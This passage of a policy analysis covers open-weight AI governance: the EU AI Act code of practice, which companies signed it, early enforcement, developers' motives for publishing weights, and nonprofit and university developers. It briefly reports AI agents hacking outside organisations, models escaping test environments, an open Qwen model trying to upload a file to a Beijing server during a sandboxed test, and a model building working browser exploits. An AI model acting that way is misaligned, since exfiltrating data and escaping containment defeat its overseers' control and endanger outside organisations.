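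Incident reporting has a similar weakness, because the deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company then has two days to report that the model led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If an attack used a private copy of an open-weight model, the developer might not learn of it for months and could still report on time.

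If a model's risks are no longer acceptable, signatories agree to restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary", for example by changing its licence. A new licence would do little to restrict existing copies, since people who downloaded a model under the MIT License already have broad permission to use it. The code's drafters adapted the rules on monitoring and theft to open weights, but kept a recall rule that only closed developers can fully follow.

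### Mistral signed after opposing rules on models

Mistral signed the code despite having opposed its legal basis, the Act's rules for AI models. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products built on AI models, not the models themselves. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was by then a Mistral adviser and shareholder, also campaigned for lighter rules. France, Germany and Italy backed a similar position and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final Act nevertheless included binding duties for model developers, along with the open-source exemption.

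In July 2025 Mensch joined other European executives in asking the EU to pause the Act for two years, and Mistral agreed to sign the code the same month. The two decisions are compatible, since a company that can't stop a law may still prefer the easiest way to comply with it. Mistral also had more reason than a foreign company to want good relations with the European regulator, because Europe is its home market.

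By signing the code, Mistral committed to adopting a safety framework if it offers a model with systemic risk. It would then have to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days of the company's final approval. Mistral has to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the regulator may know much more than the public about which results would lead Mistral to withhold a model. The Seoul commitments, which Mistral signed in 2024, are stricter on this point because they call for a published framework.

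### Meta and the other American companies

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta also claimed that the code restricts innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews when the Commission announced the first 26 signatories. A closed developer could have made the same complaints, so they don't explain why an open-weight developer in particular would refuse. Mistral's signature shows that publishing weights did not by itself prevent a developer from signing.

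Google shared some of Meta's doubts but signed, warning that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules overreach. Meta turned down even the safety chapter, which suggests that copyright was not its main objection. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM signed the whole code. OpenAI and Amazon publish some weights, so the rules on downloads matter for them as well as for Mistral, which also signed.

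Meta later signed a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content, as did Mistral, according to Huxiu. A company can meet most of that code by changing its own products, whereas the earlier code's safety chapter would let the AI Office see the test results and reasoning behind each release of a model with systemic risk.

### Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai

As of September 2026, none of these four companies was on the European Commission's list of signatories. Nvidia was also missing, so only three of the nine developers compared in the first section had signed. The list does not show whether the Chinese companies rejected the code, ignored it or expected their models to fall below the threshold.

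Huxiu's commentary on the labelling code suggests one possible motive for not signing. About 190 organisations had signed that code by August 2026, but none of the main Chinese model developers had. The commentary argues that if these companies sign European codes to win customers, they may attract attention from Chinese officials who want to limit exports of advanced models, but if they don't sign, they face higher compliance costs in Europe. This is one commentator's view, and the reasoning may apply less to a safety code than to a labelling code.

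European regulators have more influence over developers that do business in Europe. Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba's cloud business and built Qwen models into its industrial software, so Alibaba has European revenue to protect. A developer that only uploads weights may have no European office or customers, so the Commission could find it hard to collect a fine.

### Did refusing to sign change what Meta must do?

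Meta has the same legal duties as if it had signed the code. The Act still requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect its models. Because it did not sign, Meta must show that its own methods meet the Act's requirements, and it loses the lighter treatment that signatories expect. The Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which the company was using by October 2026, could form part of its evidence, but Meta would have to address any legal requirements the framework doesn't cover.

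For some of Meta's models, the release date matters more than whether Meta signed the code. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, explains that providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. This later deadline applies to Llama 4, which came out in April 2025. Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, gets no such delay if Meta offers it in the EU. The open-source exemption is unlikely to help much, because the model's licence probably doesn't qualify and, with 816 billion weights, the model may well be over the compute threshold.

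Meta can also avoid some European duties by staying out of the market. Its usage terms for Llama 4 withheld the licence from people and companies based in the EU. This reduces Meta's legal exposure but does not keep the model files out of Europe once they are online.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026 the AI Office could engage with model providers only informally, but it can now compel them to respond (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Before that date, the EU amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as AI used in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028 (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*), but it did not delay enforcement for general-purpose models. A regulation setting out how the Commission evaluates models and conducts cases that could end in fines entered into force on 10 August (Future of Life Institute,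 *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so this account comes from the side receiving the requests. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

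The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security, and more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after it becomes public. The last question would be awkward for an open-weight developer. Virkkunen did not name the companies, so Meta, Mistral or a Chinese developer could have been among them. Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply to Euractiv.

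In discussing its inquiries, the Commission has named two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both are mainly closed, and their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked both companies in November how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

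If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company. It can also test models, order specific measures and impose fines of up to 3% of annual turnover for breaking the rules. But it has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began. The experts behind the safety chapter had called for 100 in the Office's AI safety unit. Uuk describes an open letter calling for the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the EU's strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

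### Before and after publication

On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls recall the Act's sharpest tool and notes that the Commission had not previously raised it in public over specific incidents. An open-weight developer could fully comply with such an order by deleting its uploads, but anyone in Europe who already had a copy would still have it.

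The Commission therefore has to influence open-weight developers before they publish a model, and it has some means of doing so. A signatory must finish its full risk assessment before placing a model on the market, approve its safety framework at least two weeks earlier, and explain in a report why the risks are acceptable. The prospect of a fine gives companies with European business a reason to assess their models carefully, even if, like Meta, they did not sign the code.

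The code does not require the Commission to approve a release. Signatories only have to give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later. This delay is tolerable for a closed model, since the Office can still ask for changes after reading the full report. But the weights of an open model could be public for three weeks before the Office sees the detailed test results. Requiring the full report some weeks before release would give the Office time to object while the weights could still be kept private.

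## Why do companies publish weights, and would they stop?

Companies publish weights partly because they believe in openness and partly because it helps them win users, hire researchers, or sell cloud services and chips. Both motives favour publishing while it helps the business, and they lead to different choices only when it hurts the business. Among DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI, DeepSeek has the strongest record of publishing its best models when it could have earned more by keeping them closed.

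### Public and commercial reasons

The first five reasons in the table concern benefits to other people, and the last four concern the company's own business. For each reason, the right-hand column gives a change in circumstances that would remove it.

| Reason | How publishing serves it | When it would stop applying |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific openness | Researchers can study the model and build on it | If they could get enough access another way |
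| Wider distribution of power | No company can cut users off | If the weights helped the already powerful most |
| National independence | A country can run the model without a foreign supplier | If rival countries gained more from it |
| Outside scrutiny | Anyone can test the model for flaws | If outsiders could test closed models equally well |
| Better defence | Defenders get strong models without a provider's restrictions | If attackers gained more than defenders |
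| Winning users from a leader | A free download attracts people who would not pay for the second-best service | If the company took the lead |
| Selling cloud capacity or chips | Everyone who runs the model needs hardware | If users ran it on a competitor's hardware |
| Recruiting | Researchers get public credit for their work | If closed laboratories offered them more |
| Setting standards | Other companies build their tools around the model | If users were too committed to leave |

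Real cases support some of the reasons companies give publicly for publishing weights. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Cohere competes with Alibaba, so it had a reason to look for faults. But because the weights were public, Cohere could run the test under conditions it chose, and others can repeat it.

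### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026 much of the American technology industry signed an open letter in defence of open weights. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action against open models, possibly including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research.

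The letter is dated 24 July. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports 32 signatories that day, but Nvidia's posted copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists only 25. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports 235 by 2 August and credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter. A later list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has about 270 signatories, including Amazon, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI, but none of the leading Chinese developers.

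The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small businesses use advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices, and that they protect customers from dependence on one supplier. They say that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, fund shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation, training one model on another's outputs, but accept that unlawful copying of closed models is a legitimate concern.

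The signatories concede that once released, "the weights are beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all made the White House commitments of 2023, and Mistral signed the Paris Call in November 2026. Having signed the statement quoted above, none of these companies could plausibly claim it did not know how publication would limit its later duties.

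The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which fits badly with their admission that developers lose control of weights when they publish them. Protections adopted after the first serious case can cover only later releases. The signatories also ask nothing of developers before publication, which is strange for the same reason.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but thought wide access was at least as likely to help attackers as defenders. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccinating a population takes years. The letter's argument that open models help defenders is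 based on cybersecurity and does not address this problem.

Many of the signatories had money at stake. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) points out that everyone commenting on the possible ban had a business interest in preventing it. Replit, which builds its services on other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. DoorDash, Uber and Spotify signed too, and companies like these mainly benefit from having more models to choose from. Their signatures show how much demand there is for open weights, but not whether any developer would keep publishing them at a loss.

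### DeepSeek

One test of a company's conviction is whether it kept publishing weights when doing so caused problems such as lost sales, pressure from investors or trouble with a government. A company that has never faced such problems is untested, so its record is weak evidence of what it would do.

In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that keeping a model closed protects it from competitors only temporarily, so the company's lasting advantage is its team. He said DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing, while its researchers gain a sense of achievement and the company earns respect. Liang called it "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", although attracting good staff is also a commercial benefit. Asked whether DeepSeek would eventually close its models, he replied, "We will not change to closed source."

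This promise was easy to make in 2024, when Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for everything. In 2026 DeepSeek took outside money for the first time, at a valuation of roughly $52 billion, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026). At a meeting that OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates to 20 May, Liang told investors that the strongest models would probably stay open. That is weaker than the 2024 promise, but he was defending openness to the people most likely to object to it.

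Liang Wenfeng's remarks come from a leaked transcript that DeepSeek had not confirmed when *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (刘, 2026) reported on it. In that account, DeepSeek aims to earn back the cost of a batch of servers in about ten months and considers this a reasonable profit. Other companies may run the same weights, but Liang thinks few have the will and ability to do it as cheaply.

Ifeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of quotations from the meeting, quotes Liang as saying that openness does not affect DeepSeek's business as long as the company wants only a limited profit, but that it would affect a company that wanted to earn a hundred times as much. Liang added that DeepSeek publishes the same model it runs on its own service and does not keep a better one for itself. If so, DeepSeek has rejected the usual compromise of selling the newest model and giving away an older one.

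DeepSeek's income comes mainly from business customers. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* argues that they must be paying for the API, because the MIT License lets anyone run the weights for free. It also cites DeepSeek's figures from February 2025, which put the theoretical daily revenue of its R1 model at $562,027, or 545% more than costs, assuming all use was billed at R1's full price. For 2026, Liang apparently gave investors a hypothetical figure of hundreds of millions of dollars from businesses.

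DeepSeek therefore passes the test, though not a severe one. It gave up larger profits and did not change its policy when it took investors' money. But Liang supplied about 20 billion of the 51 billion yuan raised, twice as much as the next largest investor, so the others were in a poor position to insist on a change. By Liang's own account, the sacrifice is also modest, and DeepSeek has not yet had to choose between publishing its weights and staying in business.

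Liang also did not base his commitment on a judgement that publishing is safe. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most intellectual work, never came up in the four hours. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy addresses safety more directly. According to ChinaTechNews, it presents open release as a way to speed up research, support innovation and let outsiders inspect a model's behaviour, but requires separate approval before the weights are published.

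### Alibaba

Alibaba has published hundreds of Qwen models, but it has changed its mind about whether to publish the best ones. From 2023 it kept the Max series closed and sold access through an API. In 2026 it announced that it would publish Qwen3.8-Max, after other Chinese companies had shown that cheap open models could win market share, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max with closed weights. 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reports that Alibaba plans to publish the small and medium models of the same generation.

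The licences follow a similar pattern. Alibaba released the version of Qwen3.8 with 27 billion weights under Apache 2.0, but wrote its own licence for Max. Businesses with revenue above $50 million over twelve months need a separate agreement to sell access to Max or build certain work assistants on it, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. This leaves Max free for students and small companies while stopping a large cloud company from using it to undercut Alibaba.

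Alibaba can afford to give the smaller models away because it also sells the cloud computing that customers use to run them. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) reports that its revenue from AI products reached 17.92 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, and that revenue from AI cloud and computing services grew 53% in a year. Someone who learns to use a free small Qwen model may later pay to run a larger one on Alibaba's cloud. Alibaba claims more than three billion downloads and 300,000 derivative models, and the makers of those derivatives have a reason to stay with Qwen.

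Alibaba fails the test with its flagships. It published one when it needed to catch up and kept the next one closed when it could claim to beat strong rivals on coding benchmarks. Selling access at $4.50 per million output tokens is a simpler explanation for that decision than safety, though safety may have played some part. Stan reports that Alibaba removed data on attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training and added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But these precautions make a model safer to publish, so they do little to explain why Alibaba kept it closed.

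### Moonshot and Mistral

Moonshot launched its Kimi chatbot in 2023 with closed models and published its first leading open-weight model, Kimi K2, in July 2025, half a year after DeepSeek's R1 became famous. The timing suggests that Moonshot was copying a strategy that had worked for DeepSeek. K2's licence also required very large commercial users to display the model's name, so Moonshot gained publicity even from users who paid it nothing. Such publicity can be very valuable to a young company with few foreign customers. Forlini reports that Replit, an American company, tried Kimi K3 soon after its release and found it "pretty exceptional" at design.

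Moonshot kept publishing in November 2026, after officials in both Washington and Beijing had discussed restrictions, which counts slightly in its favour. But neither government had stopped open releases, and publishing weights was still bringing Moonshot users. It also sold Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing the weights, so it briefly faced no competition from other companies running the model. It would be stronger evidence if Moonshot took a clear lead over its rivals and still published.

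Mistral has always mixed open and paid models. It became known in 2023 for small models under Apache 2.0, then offered its first Mistral Large only as a paid service in February 2024. That July, it published the weights of Mistral Large 2 for research but charged companies for commercial use. In 2025 it kept Mistral Medium 3 closed, then released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 later that year. The open models appeal to European customers partly for reasons of national independence, since customers can run them without relying on an American or Chinese service. This independence also helps Mistral make money, because banks and governments that want to run a model themselves will often pay for help.

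By that test, Mistral is committed to publishing some good models, but not always its best one. It has closed models when it needed the income and opened them again when strong free alternatives appeared. Commercial interest would also explain why it signed a letter about American leadership, since American limits on open weights could affect a French company's sales too.

### Nvidia and OpenAI

Nvidia has the plainest business reason of the six. Anyone running an open-weight model needs chips, so Nvidia sells more of them when good models are free. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Nvidia customers, are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by designing their own chips. If they succeed, the many smaller companies that run open models could become Nvidia's main customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share the July letter, writing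 that open models strengthen safety and enable sovereignty.

Publishing weights has never been costly for Nvidia, so there is no way to tell from its record whether it would continue if it were. Nvidia gains even when a competitor publishes the better model, as long as people run it on Nvidia's hardware. Its support for open weights is therefore likely to last, but for commercial reasons. Nvidia would probably change its position sooner in response to a serious threat to chip sales than to an argument about misuse.

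OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and then kept its main language models closed until gpt-oss in August 2025. By then, DeepSeek had shown how much attention a free model could attract, and Sam Altman had said in January 2025 that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. OpenAI presented gpt-oss in national terms, as a way to "expand democratic AI rails", in a statement quoted by Awesome Capital (2025). Amazon offered the models on Bedrock the next day. It had not sold OpenAI's models before, so open weights gave OpenAI a new way to reach Amazon's cloud customers.

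OpenAI has kept its strongest models closed, so releasing gpt-oss put little of its income at risk. More than a year after that release, gpt-oss is still OpenAI's leading open-weight model. OpenAI never promised more, but its record gives no reason to expect it to publish a model that would compete with its paid ones.

OpenAI's support for the July letter may have had a different motive. The day before, its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing". Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have been worried about the government deciding which models companies can sell. OpenAI had recently had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, and the administration had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market in June. If so, OpenAI may have opposed limits on open weights because it feared that limits on closed models would follow.

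### What an agreement could offer

A company that publishes for commercial reasons will stop when something else is more profitable. Governments could change which option is more profitable by making developers liable for careless releases, or by buying only models that have passed certain tests. But the effect lasts only as long as the incentive does. In November Alibaba chose to keep its flagship closed, which an agreement might have struggled to achieve a few months earlier. If DeepSeek or Moonshot takes enough of its customers, Alibaba may publish the next one. The best time to ask Alibaba for a binding rule on flagships is while it is keeping them closed anyway, because it would give up little by agreeing.

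Offering money to stop is less useful when a developer publishes on principle. Liang has already accepted lower profits for the sake of openness, so the payment would have to be very large, and it might offend the researchers whom openness helps him retain. Evidence of harm is more likely to work, but its effect depends on which principle the developer holds. A developer that publishes to help defenders should reconsider if attackers turn out to benefit more, but one that publishes to prevent a few companies from controlling AI could accept the same evidence and still think publication worth the harm.

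That second developer might agree to reciprocal limits. Mark Zuckerberg has described leading laboratories keeping powerful models for themselves as the most dangerous scenario. On this view, an agreement that restricted only open-weight developers would make the danger worse. Meta would have more reason to accept an agreement that also limited how closed laboratories use their strongest models internally. But Meta keeps Muse Wonder closed, so it would have to accept those limits too.

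### Mixed and hidden motives

An obvious objection is that nobody can sort companies this way. A company, or even one person, can have several motives for the same policy. Liang, for example, cites staff morale, benefit to society and the company's chances of success. Founders can leave or change their minds, and staff may disagree with them. Rivals see only releases and public statements, and a commercial company has a strong incentive to present its strategy as a principle.

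The objection applies to the cost test too. A start-up may publish at a loss because its investors hope to dominate the market later, and while the money lasts this looks like conviction. A company that stops publishing may have found a danger or may want more revenue, and it will probably cite the danger either way. People also suspect the motives of closed developers. Amodei wrote the July reply partly because people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, and such a ban would have helped its business.

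The objection rules out any agreement that relies on judging a developer's sincerity. It weakens the test less as a forecasting tool, because rivals can observe much of what matters: whether a company published its flagship, how long it sold the model first, what the licence forbids, and how much it earns from cloud services or chips. A rival could have guessed from these facts that Alibaba might withhold the weights of its next flagship, even without knowing what anyone there believed about openness. A promise to withhold certain models should therefore specify what happens if a competitor publishes an equivalent one, since that is when a commercial signatory will most want to leave.

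## Which pledges reach nonprofits, universities and states?

Few of the joint pledges reach nonprofits, universities or states, as governments wrote them mainly for companies. The clearest exception is the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi that makes the Falcon models. It was among the first sixteen organisations to make the Seoul commitments, the news platform Nordot reported. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the Swiss universities behind the Apertus model, EleutherAI, and Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) made neither the Seoul nor the White House commitments.

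### What these developers publish

Most of these developers publish more than commercial ones do. They often release training data, code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. The Apertus and K2 Horizon entries in the table rely mainly on launch announcements by the Swiss national supercomputing centre (CSCS, 2026) and MBZUAI (2026).

| Developer | Recent model | Who pays | What is public | Safety measures |
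|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 (US) | Olmo 3.1, December 2025, 32 billion weights | A foundation set up from Paul Allen's estate; US government; Nvidia | Weights, data, code, checkpoints | Responsible-use guidelines |
| ETH Zurich and EPFL (Switzerland) | Apertus 1.5, July 2026, 70 billion weights | Swiss public funds; Swisscom | Weights, data, training recipe | Acceptable use policy; charter |
| MBZUAI (UAE) | K2 Horizon, September 2026, 375 billion weights | Abu Dhabi government | Weights; data and code for at least one smaller version | Refusal tests on an earlier model |
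| TII (UAE) | Falcon-H1R, January 2026, 7 billion weights | Abu Dhabi government | Weights, technical report | Acceptable use policy; Seoul commitments |
| EleutherAI (US) | Deep Ignorance, August 2025, 7 billion weights | Donors, companies and grants | Weights, data, checkpoints | Removed dangerous biology from training data |

Ai2's newest models are much smaller than Olmo 3.1. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights for studying how abilities develop during training. Olmicro is meant to update EleutherAI's 2023 Pythia models, which researchers have used for the same purpose. The next day Ai2 released a research agent with 4 billion weights, described in its *Introducing DR Tulu 2*.

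Apertus has the most formal terms of use. According to the model card, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, anyone who downloads version 1.5 from its official page must accept the acceptable use policy and share an email address and username. The developers provide no output filter. They plan to release new weights at least twice a year, partly to handle requests to delete personal data, and strongly advise users to install them every six months. These updates are a mild, voluntary substitute for a recall, and their purpose is to protect privacy rather than prevent misuse. The developers could also use the email addresses to warn people about a dangerous flaw, which they couldn't do if downloads were anonymous.

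MBZUAI announced that all six K2 Horizon models came with weights, code and training data. However, the university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) says in its card for the largest model, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, that the final weights are out but the data and training code "will be released". The data and code for the version with 7 billion weights are already public, according to Hugging Face's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*.

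The model card for the flagship, K2 Horizon, gives 18 benchmark results, none of which measures dangerous abilities or refusals. MBZUAI released more safety information in December 2025 with K2 V2, a much smaller model. *MBZUAI releases K2 V2 open-source reasoning model*, from Middle East AI News, reports that K2 V2 gave safe answers or refusals about 86% of the time across 72 adversarial tests, and over 95% of the time in chemistry and biology. Those results apply only to the unmodified model.

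### What the Seoul signatures cover in Abu Dhabi

TII signed the Seoul commitments, but they have hardly applied to its models. They define frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and a Falcon model with 7 billion weights falls far short of that. TII had still committed to publishing a safety framework by February 2025. The evaluator METR counted twelve developers with such policies in late 2025, and TII was not one of them.

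G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, also signed in Seoul and published a framework. In January 2026 it released K2 Think V2 with the university MBZUAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, according to MBZUAI. Because G42 helped release that model, its promises could reasonably apply to it if the model counted as frontier AI. They would not apply to K2 Horizon, which MBZUAI launched in its own name. A state with both a signatory company and a non-signatory university can therefore move a release outside the commitments by changing which of them publishes it, though there is no sign that Abu Dhabi did this on purpose.

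### How far behind are their models?

On 26 November 2026, K2 Horizon scored 18 on the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and factual knowledge. It tied with Reflection's Beam and beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which scored 14. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 47, followed by Tencent's Hy4 with 35. GLM-5.3 scored 32 and Mistral Large 4 scored 26, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Open Source Models*.

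Olmo, Apertus and Falcon do not appear in that comparison. Olmo 3.1 scored 13.9 on an older version of the index, as quoted in Design for Online's *AllenAI*. The best open-weight model of April 2026 scored 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026). These scores can't be compared with the November ones, but they suggest a very large gap. According to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Apertus has passed four million downloads and still has weaknesses on key tasks. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models".

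The commercial models are already good enough at hacking to cause concern. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who can download GLM-5.3 has little reason to choose Olmo or Apertus. The risk from K2 Horizon is harder to dismiss, because in its developers' own comparison it scored 70.2% on a test of working in a computer terminal, against 77.9% for GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. It should be tested before anyone assumes it is harmless.

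A general index can also miss specialised models. In 2025 the Arc Institute, an American nonprofit, published Evo 2, which models DNA. Its developers worried about misuse, so they excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Such a model could matter for biological risk even if it scored zero on tests of office work and coding. The conclusion that non-commercial developers add little to frontier risk therefore applies only to their current general language models.

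### Conditions on money and computing time

Funders can set terms before training starts, a form of control that pledges lack. The owner of a public supercomputer is especially well placed to do this, since it knows roughly how large a training run will be when it allocates the computing time. The Swiss centre committed over 10 million hours of processor time to Apertus and related models, according to Swisscom (2025). It could have required tests for dangerous abilities in return. But it also releases Apertus jointly with the two universities, so it would partly be checking its own project.

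Public funders more often set conditions that encourage publication. The European Commission's Large AI Grand Challenge gave four companies a total of €1 million and eight million hours of supercomputer time. In return, the winners had to release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. One winner, Tilde of Latvia, used its share to train TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages, and published the weights in September 2025. The largest American award of this kind also has openness as its stated purpose. Ai2 (2025) reports that the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia jointly gave $152 million to the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure project, which Ai2 leads.

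These terms make sense if the public should benefit from what it paid for, but they become awkward if a funded model turns out to be dangerous. Under the Commission's rule, a developer could publish its findings and keep the weights private. A grant that requires developers to release the weights would need an exception, agreed in advance, for models that fail safety tests.

Ai2's recent history shows how much influence a funder can have. In 2026 the foundation that supports Ai2 turned towards applied uses of AI and began funding the institute proposal by proposal. According to GeekWire, this contributed to the departure of several top researchers, including the chief executive, Ali Farhadi. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reported that Microsoft's hires included Hanna Hajishirzi, who led the work on OLMo. The foundation changed its terms for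 reasons unrelated to safety, but if a new application process can contribute to these departures, a safety condition could change what a laboratory releases.

The most important outside condition on Abu Dhabi concerns chips. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced processors or their equivalent, provided it met security and reporting requirements. Those requirements mainly govern who can access the hardware. The government could add conditions on publishing the weights of models trained on it, but these would go beyond what it requires of American companies.

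### University review and publication norms

University ethics boards are poorly suited to reviewing model releases. In the United States, they mainly protect people who take part in research, and under federal rules they should not weigh the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A team that trains a model on existing text may have no human participants, and therefore no need for board review.

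Stanford has tried something closer to what is needed, a safety condition on one of its main AI grant programmes. Researchers cannot receive money until they have described how their project could harm society and what they will do about it, and a panel has responded. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers surveyed afterwards, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, according to the team that ran it. The condition is apparently popular, but the review takes place at the start, when nobody knows how capable a model will be, so a project that trains large models would need a second review before release.

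US policy on dangerous biological research has a similar gap. Rules issued in May 2024 placed duties on institutions that receive federal research money, but only encouraged them to oversee AI models that could help design pathogens. A year later President Trump ordered a replacement for the policy.

Publication norms among these developers mostly favour releasing everything. *K2-V2* (2025) describes its model as "360-open", a label for publishing the whole process of making a model. Conferences apply some pressure against this. NeurIPS, one of the largest in AI, asks authors which safeguards they have put in place when they release a model with a high risk of misuse. A developer can avoid the question by posting the weights without submitting a paper. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no commonly adopted standard for when to release an advanced model openly.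 They want release decisions to depend on demonstrated safety, and complain that people often treat openness as a goal in itself. That criticism applies more to universities and nonprofits, whose mission includes openness, than to companies.

### Research exemptions

The EU's AI Act exempts models developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that a university trains and studies internally qualifies. Apertus probably doesn't, because the canton of Ticino uses it to translate government documents and the news site Bajour uses it to prepare a newsletter. Its developers have not tried to rely on the exemption, and they publish documents for the Act and its code of practice. These include a public summary of the training data. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the summary's general-information section 82 out of 100 for completeness but 48 for clarity.

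Whether the Act's heavier duties apply depends more on a model's training compute than on the exemption. Apertus used 70 billion weights per token and trained on 17 trillion tokens, which took about 7.1 × 10^24 operations, or 71% of the threshold for systemic risk. K2 Horizon uses 23 billion weights per token, so it would have needed about 72 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Both may therefore fall outside the safety rules because of their training compute, regardless of who made them.

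American state laws distinguish more between types of developer. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it that June, exempted accredited universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. These limits spare small laboratories much paperwork, but their weakness is that a criminal can use published weights equally well whether a company or a university trained them.

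### Should an agreement leave them out?

One argument for leaving these groups out is that their models add little risk while much stronger commercial models are free to download. Their open releases also have considerable research value. Ai2 reports that outsiders have used its open materials to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge, and to trace where a model's reasoning comes from. Such work often needs training data and checkpoints, which most commercial developers withhold. Compliance would also take up a larger share of these groups' resources. Ai2 had roughly 200 staff in March 2026, according to GeekWire, and assigning researchers to write risk reports would leave fewer to do research.

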